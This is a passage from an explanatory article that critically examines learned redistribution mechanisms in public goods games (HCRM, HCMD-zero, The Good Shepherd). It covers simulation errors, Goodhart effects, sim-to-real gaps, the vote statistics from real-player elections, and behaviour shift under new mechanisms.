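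### Shared errors and gradual search

The example of 100 mechanisms assumes independent errors, but every candidate in HCRM's training faced the same rival, so their errors could be partly shared. If real players would earn less under liberal egalitarian than simulated ones do, every candidate's simulated share is too low by a similar amount. An error shared equally by all the candidates doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect which one the search selects. If three quarters of the error variance in the example were shared, the independent part would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the winner would score 53.8% on average instead of 57.5%. The shared part would still raise or lower all the scores together, and could even make the winner's score too low.

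Gradient search adjusts one mechanism in small steps rather than choosing from a list. Successive versions have nearly the same errors, so 10,000 updates are far from 10,000 independent candidates. But the search follows the slope of the simulated share, which is the slope of the true share plus the slope of the error. Near the mechanism's true best, the true slope is close to zero, so most of the remaining slope is error. Suppose *x* measures how harshly a mechanism treats low contributors, and its true share is $50+4x-2x^2$, which peaks at 52% when *x* = 1. If the simulated players mind harshness less than people do, and this adds 2*x* points, the simulated share is $50+6x-2x^2$. Both shares rise as *x* goes from 0 to 1. From 1 to 1.5, the simulated share rises from 54% to 54.5% while the true share falls from 52% to 51.5%.

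Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated physics. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call it simulation optimisation bias and prove that it arises even when the simulators are right on average and the optimiser adjusts continuous parameters. They write that any optimisation method will exploit a simulator's imperfections, which can damage the robot.

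The mechanism can learn to exploit errors in the contribution and voting models because those errors are the same in every batch. Running more simulated games averages out the random variation in each update's 2,048 votes, but it does not remove these errors.

### Payouts that nobody had faced

In the examples so far, the error has the same typical size for every mechanism. But a network trained on recordings is likely to make larger errors in situations the recordings do not cover, and optimisation tends to produce such situations. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar payouts required the virtual players "to generalize beyond the training dataset". HCRM returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their endowment. None of the three hand-written mechanisms has such a threshold, so recordings made under them would contain little evidence of how people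 react to one. The recordings also included games under earlier versions of HCRM, which narrowed this gap, but the study does not report by how much.

*Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimisation moves beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. It is harder to foresee than the ordinary curse because nothing within that range shows where the measure will stop tracking the goal. A contribution network, for example, outputs probabilities even for games unlike any it has seen.

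A few very large errors can be worse than many moderate ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that is the sum of a goal and an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, higher scores near the top go with worse results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal. Vote shares can't fall outside 0–100%, so the theorems about extreme values don't carry over directly, but the danger is similar. Suppose one mechanism in the example of 100 had an error of 20 points because simulated head players kept contributing where real ones would stop. Its simulated share would be 70%, and it would almost certainly win.

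The mechanism trained on rational players may be a real case of this kind. When endowments were unequal, it learned to pay out mainly to the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, and the groups earned less than under HCRM. Training is unlikely to have produced this scheme unless it did well among the simulated players, so they must have reacted to it differently from real people.

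Newer kinds of simulated participant also extrapolate badly. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) used written profiles of human behaviour to make language models play economic games as people do. Higher scores mean a closer match to human results. A profile built for public goods games scored 65.5 on those games. A profile built for games in which players try to undercut each other's number scored −68.0 on public goods games, far worse than using no profile. HCRM's simulated players faced a smaller change, a new payout rule in the same game, so these scores don't measure how badly transfer failed for HCRM.

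### Remedies and their costs

Stopping early keeps the mechanism closer to the recorded games. Balaguer and colleagues allowed 2,000 updates in each intermediate round of HCMD-zero, then collected new human data under the changed mechanism. They note that more updates per round force the player models to extrapolate further, while fewer updates mean more rounds and more paid participants. Each of their seven rounds needed between 42 and 101 groups. They allowed 10,000 updates in the last round, so the longest optimisation had no later round to correct the player models.

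A small mechanism without memory has fewer ways to exploit the simulated players. HCRM can't, for example, treat a simulated player well for five rounds and then exploit its slowness to react. It also can't punish repeated free riding or forgive a single lapse, as a human referee could. Koster and colleagues left out memory to make the mechanism easier to explain and to protect players' privacy, so any protection against model error is a side effect.

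The mechanism trained on eight endowment settings to prevent overfitting, though real groups would play only five. A trick that works on simulated players with 4 coins may fail on those with 3 or 5. Widening the range stops the mechanism from specialising, but it also makes the simulated players extrapolate more, because the recordings had few or no games under most of these settings.

A mechanism can also train against several player models at once, so that a flaw in one has less influence. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias does not grow, and generally shrinks, as the number of simulators rises. They stop training when a policy optimised from scratch on a new set of simulators would do little better on that set than the current policy. Their policies, trained only in simulation, worked on two physical balancing devices without further training. *Learning to Cooperate with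 Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained game-playing agents with many partners drawn from a learned model of how players behave. With real people as partners, one of these agents scored 88, while an agent trained directly on the same population of simulated partners scored 64. The method did poorly when the data used to build the partner model lacked variety.

Training against more models takes more computing time, and it removes only the errors that differ between them. Ten networks fitted to the same recordings are likely to be wrong in similar ways about a payout that no recording contains. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models, each playing the user of an AI agent, with 451 people on the same tasks. The models were more cooperative and more alike than the people were, so averaging them would leave much of the error.

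Neither 2022 study reports training against several separately fitted contribution models. As a related check, Koster and colleagues trained mechanisms on versions of their rational players with different learning rates and starting generosity, then tested each mechanism on the other versions. The settings they chose transferred somewhat better than the alternatives.

Smith and Winkler correct the score by combining it with a prior estimate. If true shares and errors have equal variance, as in the example of the 60.6% winner, the correction halves the score's distance from 50%. This makes the forecast more realistic but usually leaves the same mechanism in first place. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. In a repeated design cycle, earlier elections could supply it if researchers recorded the simulated and real share of every mechanism they tested.

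### Simulated and real votes side by side

Koster and colleagues publish both sets of vote shares for HCRM against the three hand-written mechanisms, in two tables of the preprint. Subtracting the human share from the simulated one gives the following gaps, in percentage points:

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | +3.7 | −1.5 | +7.8 |
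| 10, 4, 4, 4 | −8.6 | −12.0 | −0.8 |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | +1.6 | −5.3 | −6.6 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | −4.6 | −5.2 | +0.4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | −3.2 | −7.8 | −12.6 |
| Average | −2.2 | −6.4 | −2.4 |

The simulated score was too low in 11 of the 15 comparisons, the opposite of what the optimiser's curse predicts. Many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, because most of the human shares against strict egalitarian and libertarian come from about 150 votes each, which gives a standard error of about 4 points even if people in the same group vote independently. The average gaps are more reliable, and all three are negative.

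An error shared by all candidates could explain this. For example, the voting formula omits the extra preference for HCRM over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian mechanisms that the regression found, so it would score HCRM too low. The search also could have inflated HCRM's score only slightly, because after 10,000 updates its simulated share against its training opponent averaged 51.5%, just 1.5 points above a tie, including any gain from error.

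The simulation overestimated HCRM's vote share most in the most unequal condition, where HCRM won 51.3% of simulated votes against liberal egalitarian but only 43.5% of real ones. This is the only one of the 15 comparisons in which the simulation predicted the wrong winner. The preprint also states that liberal egalitarian was optimal in simulations under these endowments, which is hard to reconcile with HCRM's 51.3%.

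Balaguer and colleagues report simulated votes only between versions of HCMD-zero, so readers have no forecast to compare with the human vote between HCMD-zero and liberal egalitarian. The common-pool study compares simulated and real groups, but not their votes. To measure the optimiser's curse separately from other errors, researchers would also need to compare simulated votes with real ones for mechanisms that no one had optimised, such as libertarian against liberal egalitarian. Koster and colleagues report a simulated election between those two, but none among real players.

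## Elections among real players

In simulation, HCRM beat all three hand-written mechanisms, but it won at most 52% of the votes against liberal egalitarian. To test whether real players would vote the same way, Koster and colleagues froze the network and recruited new players in the UK and the USA through two crowdsourcing websites. They set HCRM against the same three mechanisms, then against one trained on rational players, and finally against people who divided the fund themselves.

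### How the elections worked

Each group played ten rounds under HCRM and ten under one rival before voting. The team counterbalanced the order, with some groups starting under HCRM and others under the rival. Otherwise, the order could have decided the vote. People are still learning in the early rounds, and under some mechanisms their contributions drift up or down, so a mechanism that always came second would do better because players were more experienced or worse because they were bored.

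In the lottery, each vote moved the odds for the last four rounds by 25 percentage points, even when the voter's three partners all agreed with each other. With only two options, an ordinary majority vote would also give nobody a reason to vote insincerely, but a player whose three partners all agreed couldn't change the outcome and might as well vote carelessly.

However, little money was at stake in the vote. Suppose one mechanism pays a head player 2 coins more per round than the other. That adds up to 8 coins over four rounds, so a 25-point change in the odds is worth 2 coins on average. By comparison, a head player who kept every coin for all 34 rounds would have 340. The payment pushed players towards an honest vote, but anyone who wanted to reward a fair referee or punish a mean one would lose very little money by doing so.

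Koster and colleagues fixed the number of players in advance and did not stop early when a result looked good. They recruited more than twice as many for the elections against liberal egalitarian as for either of the others, because the simulations predicted that this contest would be the closest.

### A test that keeps groups together

When four people have just played the same two games, their votes are correlated. If contributions collapsed under one mechanism, all four will probably vote for the other. An ordinary binomial test would count those votes as four independent pieces of evidence, even though they are closer to a single piece.

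The team therefore used a permutation test that keeps each group's votes together. Its starting assumption is that players have no preference between the two mechanisms, so a group that voted 3 to 1 for HCRM could just as easily have voted 3 to 1 against it. For each group, the program randomly either reverses all four votes or leaves them alone. It then adds up HCRM's votes across all groups, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The P value is the fraction of these totals that are at least as high as the real one.

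How much this matters depends on how close the election is. HCRM's vote share against liberal egalitarian was 4.5 points above a tie, from 1,744 votes. If all the votes were independent, that would be 3.8 standard errors above a tie, which is very unlikely to be chance. If every group had voted as a block, it would be 1.9. The real figure is somewhere in between, or even above 3.8, since head and tail players often wanted opposite things and a group that splits evenly doesn't change the lead.

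The tests in the journal article are also one-tailed, so they can show that HCRM did better than a tie but not that it lost.

### The votes against the hand-written mechanisms

HCRM won all three contests overall. It took 513 of 776 votes (66%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 716 (63%) against the libertarian rule and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule, each with a P value below 0.001.

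Some of the published counts are inconsistent, though the differences don't change which rule won any election. In their text, Koster and colleagues divide the 450 votes against libertarian by 740, as they did in the preprint, and report 60.8%, but the article's figure shows 716 votes. The text also gives 2,508 as the number of participants in these elections, which leaves out the 776 who played under strict egalitarian. Including them brings the number to 3,284, which is needed to reach the article's total of 4,776 people for its first three experiments.

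The article's vote counts change some of the gaps between simulated and real votes given earlier, which came from the preprint. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, HCRM won 162 votes against liberal egalitarian. That is 43.5% of the 372 votes in the preprint, but 46.0% of the 352 in the article's figure. Using the article's total, the simulation overestimated HCRM by 5.3 points in this condition instead of 7.8. Against libertarian, it underestimated HCRM by an average of 8.4 points instead of 6.4.

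The figure also separates the votes of head and tail players. The table gives HCRM's vote share among all players, with its shares among tail and head players in brackets.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% (67, 27) | 66% (81, 20) | 46% (41, 61) |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% (81, 40) | 67% (85, 11) | 52% (49, 60) |
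| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% (70, 41) | 61% (72, 30) | 58% (57, 63) |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% (68, 72) | 59% (70, 26) | 52% (56, 40) |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% (71, 71) | 62% (60, 66) | 65% (65, 62) |

HCRM won a majority against libertarian in the unequal games only because of the tail players, who gave it 77% of their votes, compared with 22% from head players. In the games with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, only 4 of the 36 head players preferred HCRM. This is understandable, since head players share nothing under libertarian. Most of them also preferred strict egalitarian to HCRM unless the other players had nearly as much as they did.

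The pattern reverses against liberal egalitarian. In the two most unequal conditions, about 60% of head players preferred HCRM, while most tail players preferred liberal egalitarian. HCRM probably treated head players better and tail players worse than liberal egalitarian did in these games, though the votes alone can't prove it. Koster and colleagues pool the two conditions and report a vote share of 47.4% for HCRM (the counts in the figure give 48.8%) with a P value of 0.897, which they describe as no reliable difference. The test is one-tailed, so a P value this close to 1 means that HCRM did worse than a tie. If players were evenly split, chance would produce a shortfall at least this large about one time in ten.

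HCRM's overall victory over liberal egalitarian depends heavily on the games with equal endowments. Excluding those games, HCRM won 711 of 1,372 votes, or 51.8%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points if the votes are independent. Together, the four unequal conditions therefore provide little evidence that people preferred the learned mechanism to the best hand-written one. The overall average of 54.5% depends on the experimenters' choice to give about a fifth of the places to groups with equal endowments.

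The bottom row of the table contains a replication that the article does not point out. When everyone has the same endowment, contributing a larger fraction is the same as contributing more coins, and the liberal egalitarian formula reduces to the libertarian one:

$$1.6\,C\,\frac{c_i/e}{C/e}=1.6\,c_i$$

The last row's elections against libertarian and liberal egalitarian were therefore the same contest, run on different people. HCRM won 62% of 128 votes in one and 65% of 372 in the other. This agreement makes HCRM's advantage among equals the best-supported result of the study. The simulated players gave HCRM 52.1% and 51.9% of the vote, which predicted the right winner but much too small a margin.

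### The policy that HCRM learned

Because HCRM has no memory, the same contributions always lead to the same shares. Koster and colleagues fed it every combination of contributions and plotted the results as a coloured square. One axis shows the fraction of the endowment that the head player gives, the other shows the average fraction that the tail players give, and the colour shows how much of the fund goes to the head player.

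HCRM's payouts resemble those of the liberal egalitarian rule. A tail player who contributes all 4 of their coins receives more than a head player who contributes 4 of 10. The main difference is that HCRM returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have.

Koster and colleagues interpret this as a sanction on free riders. But under liberal egalitarian, a player who contributes nothing already receives nothing. The threshold changes the outcome for players who contribute a little. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, the tail players give everything, and the head player gives 2 coins. The fund grows to 22.4. Liberal egalitarian pays the head player one sixteenth of it, or 1.4 coins, so the head player ends with 9.4. If the payout is zero instead, the head player ends with 8, compared with 10 for contributing nothing. The threshold makes a token contribution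 the worst choice, so the head player has to choose between keeping everything and giving much more.

Whatever HCRM withholds from a low contributor goes to the other players, because the shares must add up to one. According to the preprint, this gives players a strong incentive to compete to contribute more. This redistribution may also explain the result among equals. Under the 1.6-coin rule, everyone gets the same return per coin. HCRM can pay high contributors more than 1.6 coins per coin by paying low contributors less, which wins elections where high contributors are the majority.

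The team reduced four players to two dimensions by averaging over the tail players, so the plotted square can't show how HCRM treats a single tail player who gives nothing while the other two give everything. People have strong views about fairness in cases like this. Koster and colleagues say that the mechanism can be "transparently described in just two dimensions", which is true of its broad shape but not of everything it does.

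The team reports that HCRM achieved a favourable trade-off between surplus and equality. Surplus is the group's total return divided by its total endowment, so it is 1 when nobody contributes and 1.6 when everybody contributes everything. In the most unequal games, the Gini coefficient of the endowments starts at 0.38, which the article says is about the level of present-day Russia.

Once HCRM's policy is known, a person could write a simple rule that shares the fund according to the fraction each player contributed and pays nothing to anyone who contributed less than half. Koster and colleagues report no election between HCRM and a hand-written rule of this kind. If the simple rule did as well, the neural network would have been useful for discovering the threshold but not needed to run the game.

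### The rival trained on rational players

The next election compared HCRM with the mechanism trained on rational players, to test whether the simulated players needed to imitate people. The two mechanisms share a voting formula, so a difference between them in a real election must come from either the contribution model or luck in training. Luck is possible because the election compares only one network of each kind.

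Of 736 new players, 421 (57.2%) preferred HCRM. When endowments were unequal, the rival's policy paid mainly the tail players, and head players stopped contributing as a result. Koster and colleagues found that groups produced a clearly lower surplus under this policy than under HCRM (t = 7.96 across the 184 groups).

They conclude that the scheme failed even under the greatest inequality, because losing the head player's money hurt everyone. The earnings support this, but the votes do so less clearly. HCRM's share of the vote was 55% with tail endowments of 2 coins, 51% with 4, 67% with 6 and 64% with 8, so it won convincingly only in the last two conditions. In the two most unequal conditions together, it won 156 of 292 votes, a little over one standard error above a tie, and its lead came from the head players. The tail players voted 113 to 106 for the rival, so even if it made them poorer,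 their votes did not show that they objected.

With equal endowments, the two mechanisms nearly tied, with HCRM winning 71 of 148 votes. Koster and colleagues suggest that rational models may describe people well when everyone starts out equal. The result is weak evidence for this, because with 148 votes the standard error is about 4 points, so HCRM's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 56%. Two different models of behaviour can also lead to similar mechanisms without either being accurate.

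The experiment is good evidence against one shortcut, training on simulated players who know the mechanism exactly and adjust to it almost at once. A designer with no recordings could still have built slower, more confused players, and might have found a better mechanism with them. Koster and colleagues conclude cautiously that human data "may be crucial" for this kind of design.

### Human referees

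The last experiment tested whether people could do HCRM's job. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 people who had already played the game and trained them as referees. Each completed a tutorial, took a 14-question quiz about example rounds, and divided the fund in three ten-round games with simulated players. After each game, the referees learned how many simulated votes they had won. They then retook the quiz, averaging 94.6%, and played a five-round refresher. In the games with real players, they earned £2 for each vote.

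All the games used endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The team chose this setting because it was one of the two hardest for HCRM, and because it creates a conflict between the head player's money and the tail players' votes. The 244 new players each played under one human referee and under HCRM, in counterbalanced order, without knowing which was which.

HCRM won 138 of the 219 votes, or 63%. (The article's text gives 62.4% and the preprint 63.3%.) Unlike the earlier elections, this count includes games in which a player dropped out. HCRM's share was almost the same, 62.2%, in the 43 groups that finished intact. Tail players preferred HCRM by 113 votes to 50, while head players leaned towards the human referees by 31 to 25.

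The difference in policy matches this split. The human referees were less willing to give the head player a very low payout, and they did not reward tail players enough for giving much of the little they had. In general, their payouts depended less on what people contributed.

Some features of this comparison are fair to the human referees, or even favour them. Unlike HCRM, they could remember earlier rounds. Their simulated votes in training came from a comparison with HCRM, so they practised against their future opponent. A computer can divide the fund at once, and players paid by the task might prefer a faster referee, so the program delayed HCRM's decisions by times drawn from a human pilot. These delays averaged 40 seconds, compared with 33 for the human referees, and there was no detectable link between a referee's speed and votes.

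Each referee had three full practice games with simulated players before the refresher, while HCRM had about five million. The article responds that the referees also had a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing, which is true but hard to compare with practice games.

A more serious problem is that HCRM and the human referees had different tasks. The referees had about half a minute to improvise each division, ten times in a row, using controls for each player's share, and were not asked to devise a rule. The experiment also compared HCRM, the product of a long search, with 61 individuals of varying skill rather than with the best of them. Koster and colleagues ask whether people could have designed an equally popular mechanism. To test that, one would let people write rules at leisure, try them out on simulated players, and enter the best one.

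The elections against hand-written rules come close to this, and HCRM did much less well in them. With the same endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, liberal egalitarian, a one-line formula that people had devised for other purposes, won 48% of the votes against HCRM, while the human referees won 37%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different groups of players. The referee experiment is evidence that dividing money by hand under time pressure is hard, but only weak evidence that machine learning finds rules that people can't.

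### What the votes establish

After playing ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, a majority of online workers in two countries preferred HCRM to each rival. They had real money at stake and no reason to misstate their preference. Koster and colleagues describe the work as a "proof-of-concept demonstration" in a simple game, and the votes support that limited claim.

The votes don't show how strongly people felt. A share of 54.5% means that HCRM won 2.2 of the four votes in an average group, whether its voters strongly preferred it or could barely tell the two mechanisms apart. The votes also don't show how HCRM would do against mechanisms that were not on the ballot. The preprint presents the choice of rivals as one way researchers keep control of the process, and that choice also affects how meaningful a win is.

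Players learned how each mechanism worked only by playing under it, whereas people can usually read a tax or pension rule. Koster and colleagues note that people can respond differently to something described than to something experienced. A rule that returns nothing to anyone who contributes less than a certain amount could look harsh in print, even to someone who did well under it. The players also didn't know that a computer had designed one or both of their mechanisms, and the article leaves open whether they would have trusted a computer's design if they had known.

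Players in the game got their wealth by luck, and voters might be less willing to redistribute from a head player who had earned the larger endowment. Players also could not save, go into debt, leave the group or complain to the others. The team recorded no personal information about the players, so nobody can use these data to check whether the result varies with age, income or politics.

Some critics object to the method's name, Democratic AI. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) calls the method "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning". This is a fair description of the experiments, in which players vote on a rule but do not propose, debate or amend it. Koster and colleagues reject government by AI. They describe the method as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives still deciding whether to adopt them.

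Searches for the study's title and dataset found no independent replication or reanalysis, though they could easily have missed one published under a different name. HCMD-zero, the other mechanism from 2022, also beat a strong hand-written rival among real players, but an overlapping team built it for the same game. *Publisher Correction* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) fixed only the order of one author's names, so the inconsistent vote counts remain in print. Koster and colleagues have published the data with a notebook that loads it, so anyone can try to resolve the inconsistencies.

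## How people adapt to a new mechanism

People contribute differently when a mechanism pays them differently, so a model fitted to games under older mechanisms can mispredict how people will play under a new one. Balaguer and colleagues call this change a behaviour shift.

Under the libertarian mechanism, for example, a head player who contributes 5 coins always gets 8 back. In the worked round, the head player contributed 5 coins under the liberal egalitarian mechanism and got 3.9 back. A network trained only on libertarian games has no examples of this outcome, so its data can't show whether people in this position give up, contribute more or wait.

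Economists know the problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in historical data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. For instance, high inflation used to go with low unemployment. If a government kept inflation permanently high to reduce unemployment, firms would come to expect the higher inflation and change their hiring, and the old relationship could break down. Lucas wanted economists to model what a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and resources, and to work out behaviour from that.

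A network trained by imitation is open to this criticism because it reproduces what people did without representing what they wanted. Some designers record people's behavior again each time the mechanism changes. Others give the simulated players goals and let them learn how to respond to it.

### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of the first approach. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

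Let θ be the parameters of a model, *D*(θ) the data that people produce once someone acts on that model, and ℓ the loss, which measures the model's errors. The theory distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

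A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss of all candidates when each is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature *x* is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε measures how far the forecast influences the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2 and *x* = 1, the stable model forecasts heads with a probability of 75%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 83%, while the true probability is 77%. This forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, and the average squared error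 is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188).

Both definitions concern only the forecaster's errors, not whether the outcome is good for anyone. The bank's model could perfectly predict defaults that its own interest rates helped cause.

When a mechanism is learned, the player model determines which mechanism the optimiser picks, and that mechanism determines how people play. Suppose all the recordings come from mechanism A, and the player model wrongly predicts that head players would stop contributing under mechanism B. It therefore predicts that B would get 40% of the votes against A, when real players would give it 60%. The designer keeps A, records more games under it and refits the model. The model becomes accurate about A, but its mistake about B goes untested, so people keep playing under A even though most would vote for B.

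*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that the data it induces cannot show to be suboptimal. That is a weak guarantee if the data come from only one mechanism. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable solutions can be far from optimal even by the forecaster's own measure, and develop methods that search for the optimum directly.

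Retraining does not always reach a stable point either. It does in the coin example, where each refit gives a new θ equal to μ + εθ, so a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in behaviour. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover the networks used here. A mechanism with a threshold may also fail the last condition, because a player who used to contribute just enough can get nothing after a small shift in the threshold.

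### HCMD-zero, one iteration at a time

HCMD-zero is a retraining procedure of this kind, with an optimiser in the middle. Each iteration has four steps.

The team first collects games and votes from new groups of people, who play under the current version of the mechanism (at the start, an untrained network).

The team then fits the contribution and voting models to all the data, including games played under earlier versions of the mechanism. The old games still contain information about how people play, and there are too few new ones to use alone. The drawback is that the models average over behaviour under mechanisms that are no longer in use.

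In the third step, the program optimises the mechanism by self-play, in which the mechanism competes for simulated votes against a copy of itself. Two identical mechanisms tie, but the program can still calculate which small change to one of them would win votes from the other. The opponent improves along with the mechanism. HCMD-zero first competes against the liberal egalitarian mechanism in the final test.

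In self-play, each version can beat the one before it while the newest still loses to the oldest. To guard against this, in the fourth step the program sets every version against every other in 100 simulated games and records the vote shares. The team stops when later versions no longer win or their advantage becomes negligible. The gains ended at the seventh iteration, after 414 groups had played.

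The stopping rule depends only on the simulated participants, so the procedure ends when they can't tell two versions apart, even if real players could. It also can't detect the trap described above, because the player models that are wrong about a mechanism are also used to assess whether further changes would help. Balaguer and colleagues write in the abstract that training makes the mechanism "more and more likely to be preferred by human participants", but the evidence for steady improvement consists of simulated votes. They report no election among real players between an early version and a late one. Such an election would have tested the claim directly and taken few resources compared with the rest of the project.

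The mechanism itself changed a great deal. In games where the tail players had 8 coins each and contributed 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund at the fourth iteration and 6.1% at the seventh. The final version pays almost nothing to low contributors, much like HCRM. The two training procedures produced similar thresholds, although HCMD-zero used 1,242 recorded games, about a quarter as many as HCRM. This makes it less likely that the threshold is an accident of one training run. But the two projects used the same game and similar player networks, and had several researchers in common, so the same mistake could have affected both.

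### Measuring the shift

The team kept all seven versions of the player models and all seven batches of data, so they could test each model on each batch. The results form a table with models as rows and batches as columns. Each entry is a cross-entropy loss, so lower is better.

Some batches are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. To make the columns comparable, Balaguer and colleagues divided each entry by the diagonal entry in its column, where the model and the data set have the same number. An entry of 1.2 therefore means that a model's loss on that batch is 20% higher than the loss of the model fitted when the batch was new.

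The table shows that losses grow as the models are tested on later data, for both contributions and votes. In the text, the team reports 23.3% for model 2 and 13.8% for model 3 for contributions in the fourth data set. These figures make sense only as the amounts by which the losses exceed the diagonal entry. The following table lists other differences between the models.

| Player model | Groups in its training data | Memory units | Trained on the fourth data set? | Relative loss on the fourth data set |
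|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 118 | 4 | No | 1.233 |
| 3 | 169 | 4 | No | 1.138 |
| 4 | 270 | 8 | Yes | 1 |

A 23.3% rise in loss is not trivial. If model 4's average loss were 1.5, it would typically give a probability of about 22% to the contribution a person actually made. Model 2's loss would then be 1.85, which corresponds to about 16%.

Balaguer and colleagues attribute the rise to behaviour shift, but the table doesn't rule out other causes. Model 4 was scored on data it had been trained on, and a model nearly always predicts its training data better than new data, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. It was also a larger network. Comparing models 2 and 3 avoids both problems, since they were the same size and neither was trained on the fourth data set. Model 2's loss is about 8% higher than model 3's. However, model 3 was trained on 43% more groups, which would probably have lowered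 its loss even if every group had played under the same mechanism.

Behaviour surely shifted to some extent, since players in the HCRM study contributed quite differently under different mechanisms, but the size of the shift is uncertain. To measure it, researchers could fit networks of the same size to equal numbers of groups from each version of the mechanism, and score them only on groups left out of the fitting. They could also have some new groups play under an old version. If a model fitted to that version predicts those groups well but predicts groups under the new version badly, the change in mechanism is responsible for the difference.

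The table also omits data from the seventh version, which the team tested against liberal egalitarian. Its last data set comes from people who played under the sixth. The final test produced recordings of people playing under the seventh version, but Balaguer and colleagues do not report how well any player model predicted their play. That comparison would show whether the last model was close to stable.

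### The final test with people

In the final test, new players played under both HCMD-zero and liberal egalitarian, in counterbalanced order. HCMD-zero won 54.3% of the votes on average, and at least half under every endowment pattern (P < 0.06, in a test that allows for correlated votes within a group).

Balaguer and colleagues say in their abstract that people preferred HCMD-zero to a strong baseline, but the result, with a P value of about 0.06, falls just short of the usual 0.05 standard. They do not give the number of voters, but the P value implies a standard error of roughly 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points, which corresponds to 330 to 480 independent votes. HCMD-zero's true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 49% to 59%. HCRM won almost the same share against the same rival, with much stronger statistical support because far more people voted.

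Apart from the votes, the two mechanisms performed similarly. Players contributed about the same amount under each, and groups achieved a similar balance between total earnings and equality. HCMD-zero seems to have at least matched the best hand-written mechanism, even though that mechanism was not part of its training. This is a considerable achievement for a procedure that began with a random rule, but the claim in the abstract is stronger.

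### Players that learn inside the simulation

In *The Good Shepherd* (2022), Balaguer, Köster and colleagues instead use simulated players that learn to pursue a goal while the mechanism is in force. The training needs no data recorded from people.

The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the mechanism stays fixed while four players learn. Each player *i* has a single number, the fraction $\rho_i$ of the endowment that it contributes. Like the rational players in the HCRM study, it moves this number after every game in the direction that would have raised its own return $R_i$:

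$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i+0.1\,\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial \rho_i}$$

After ten such steps, the outer loop adjusts the mechanism to increase the players' average return, summed over all ten steps. The program then draws new players with random starting points and repeats the process, 5,000 times in all. The calculation accounts for how each payout changes what the players learn, and how that changes every later game.

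Summing earnings over all ten games favors a mechanism that raises contributions early. Suppose four players start each game with 10 coins. Under one mechanism, they contribute half their coins for eight games and then all of them. Under another, they contribute half for two games and then 90%. Each player earns 136 coins in total under the first mechanism and 149 under the second, even though contributions end higher under the first.

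How fast players adapt can matter a lot under the libertarian mechanism, which rewards every contribution. With these learning rates, a player with an endowment of 1 raises the contributed fraction by 0.06 per step, and one with an endowment of 0.3 raises it by 0.018. After ten steps, the poorer player's fraction has risen by only 0.18. A mechanism with steeper rewards can do better with the same players.

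The objective does not account for fairness. The mechanism returns the whole fund, so the group's total return is its endowment plus 0.6 for every unit contributed. Raising the average return is therefore the same as raising contributions to the fund, however unequally the mechanism divides it.

The team then tested the trained mechanism on 236 groups of people, with endowments of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each group first played under equal sharing and then under two mechanisms, drawn from the trained one and its alternatives, for ten steps each. In a plot of the results, groups earned more under the trained mechanism than under the alternatives, and the team conclude that it "could withstand a basic transfer" to people. They show standard errors but don't report the size of the difference or a significance test.

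The missing data are a larger concern. When a player dropped out, the program substituted random actions. The researchers later deleted these from the analysis, which removed 39% of all responses. As in the HCRM pilots, the remaining players may have reacted to the random actions, and deleting them does not undo that. If people who earned little were more likely to leave, the average earnings of those who stayed would be too high. Balaguer and colleagues do not report dropouts separately for each mechanism, so readers can't check whether this favoured the trained one. The players also did not vote, so the experiment can't show whether they liked the mechanism.

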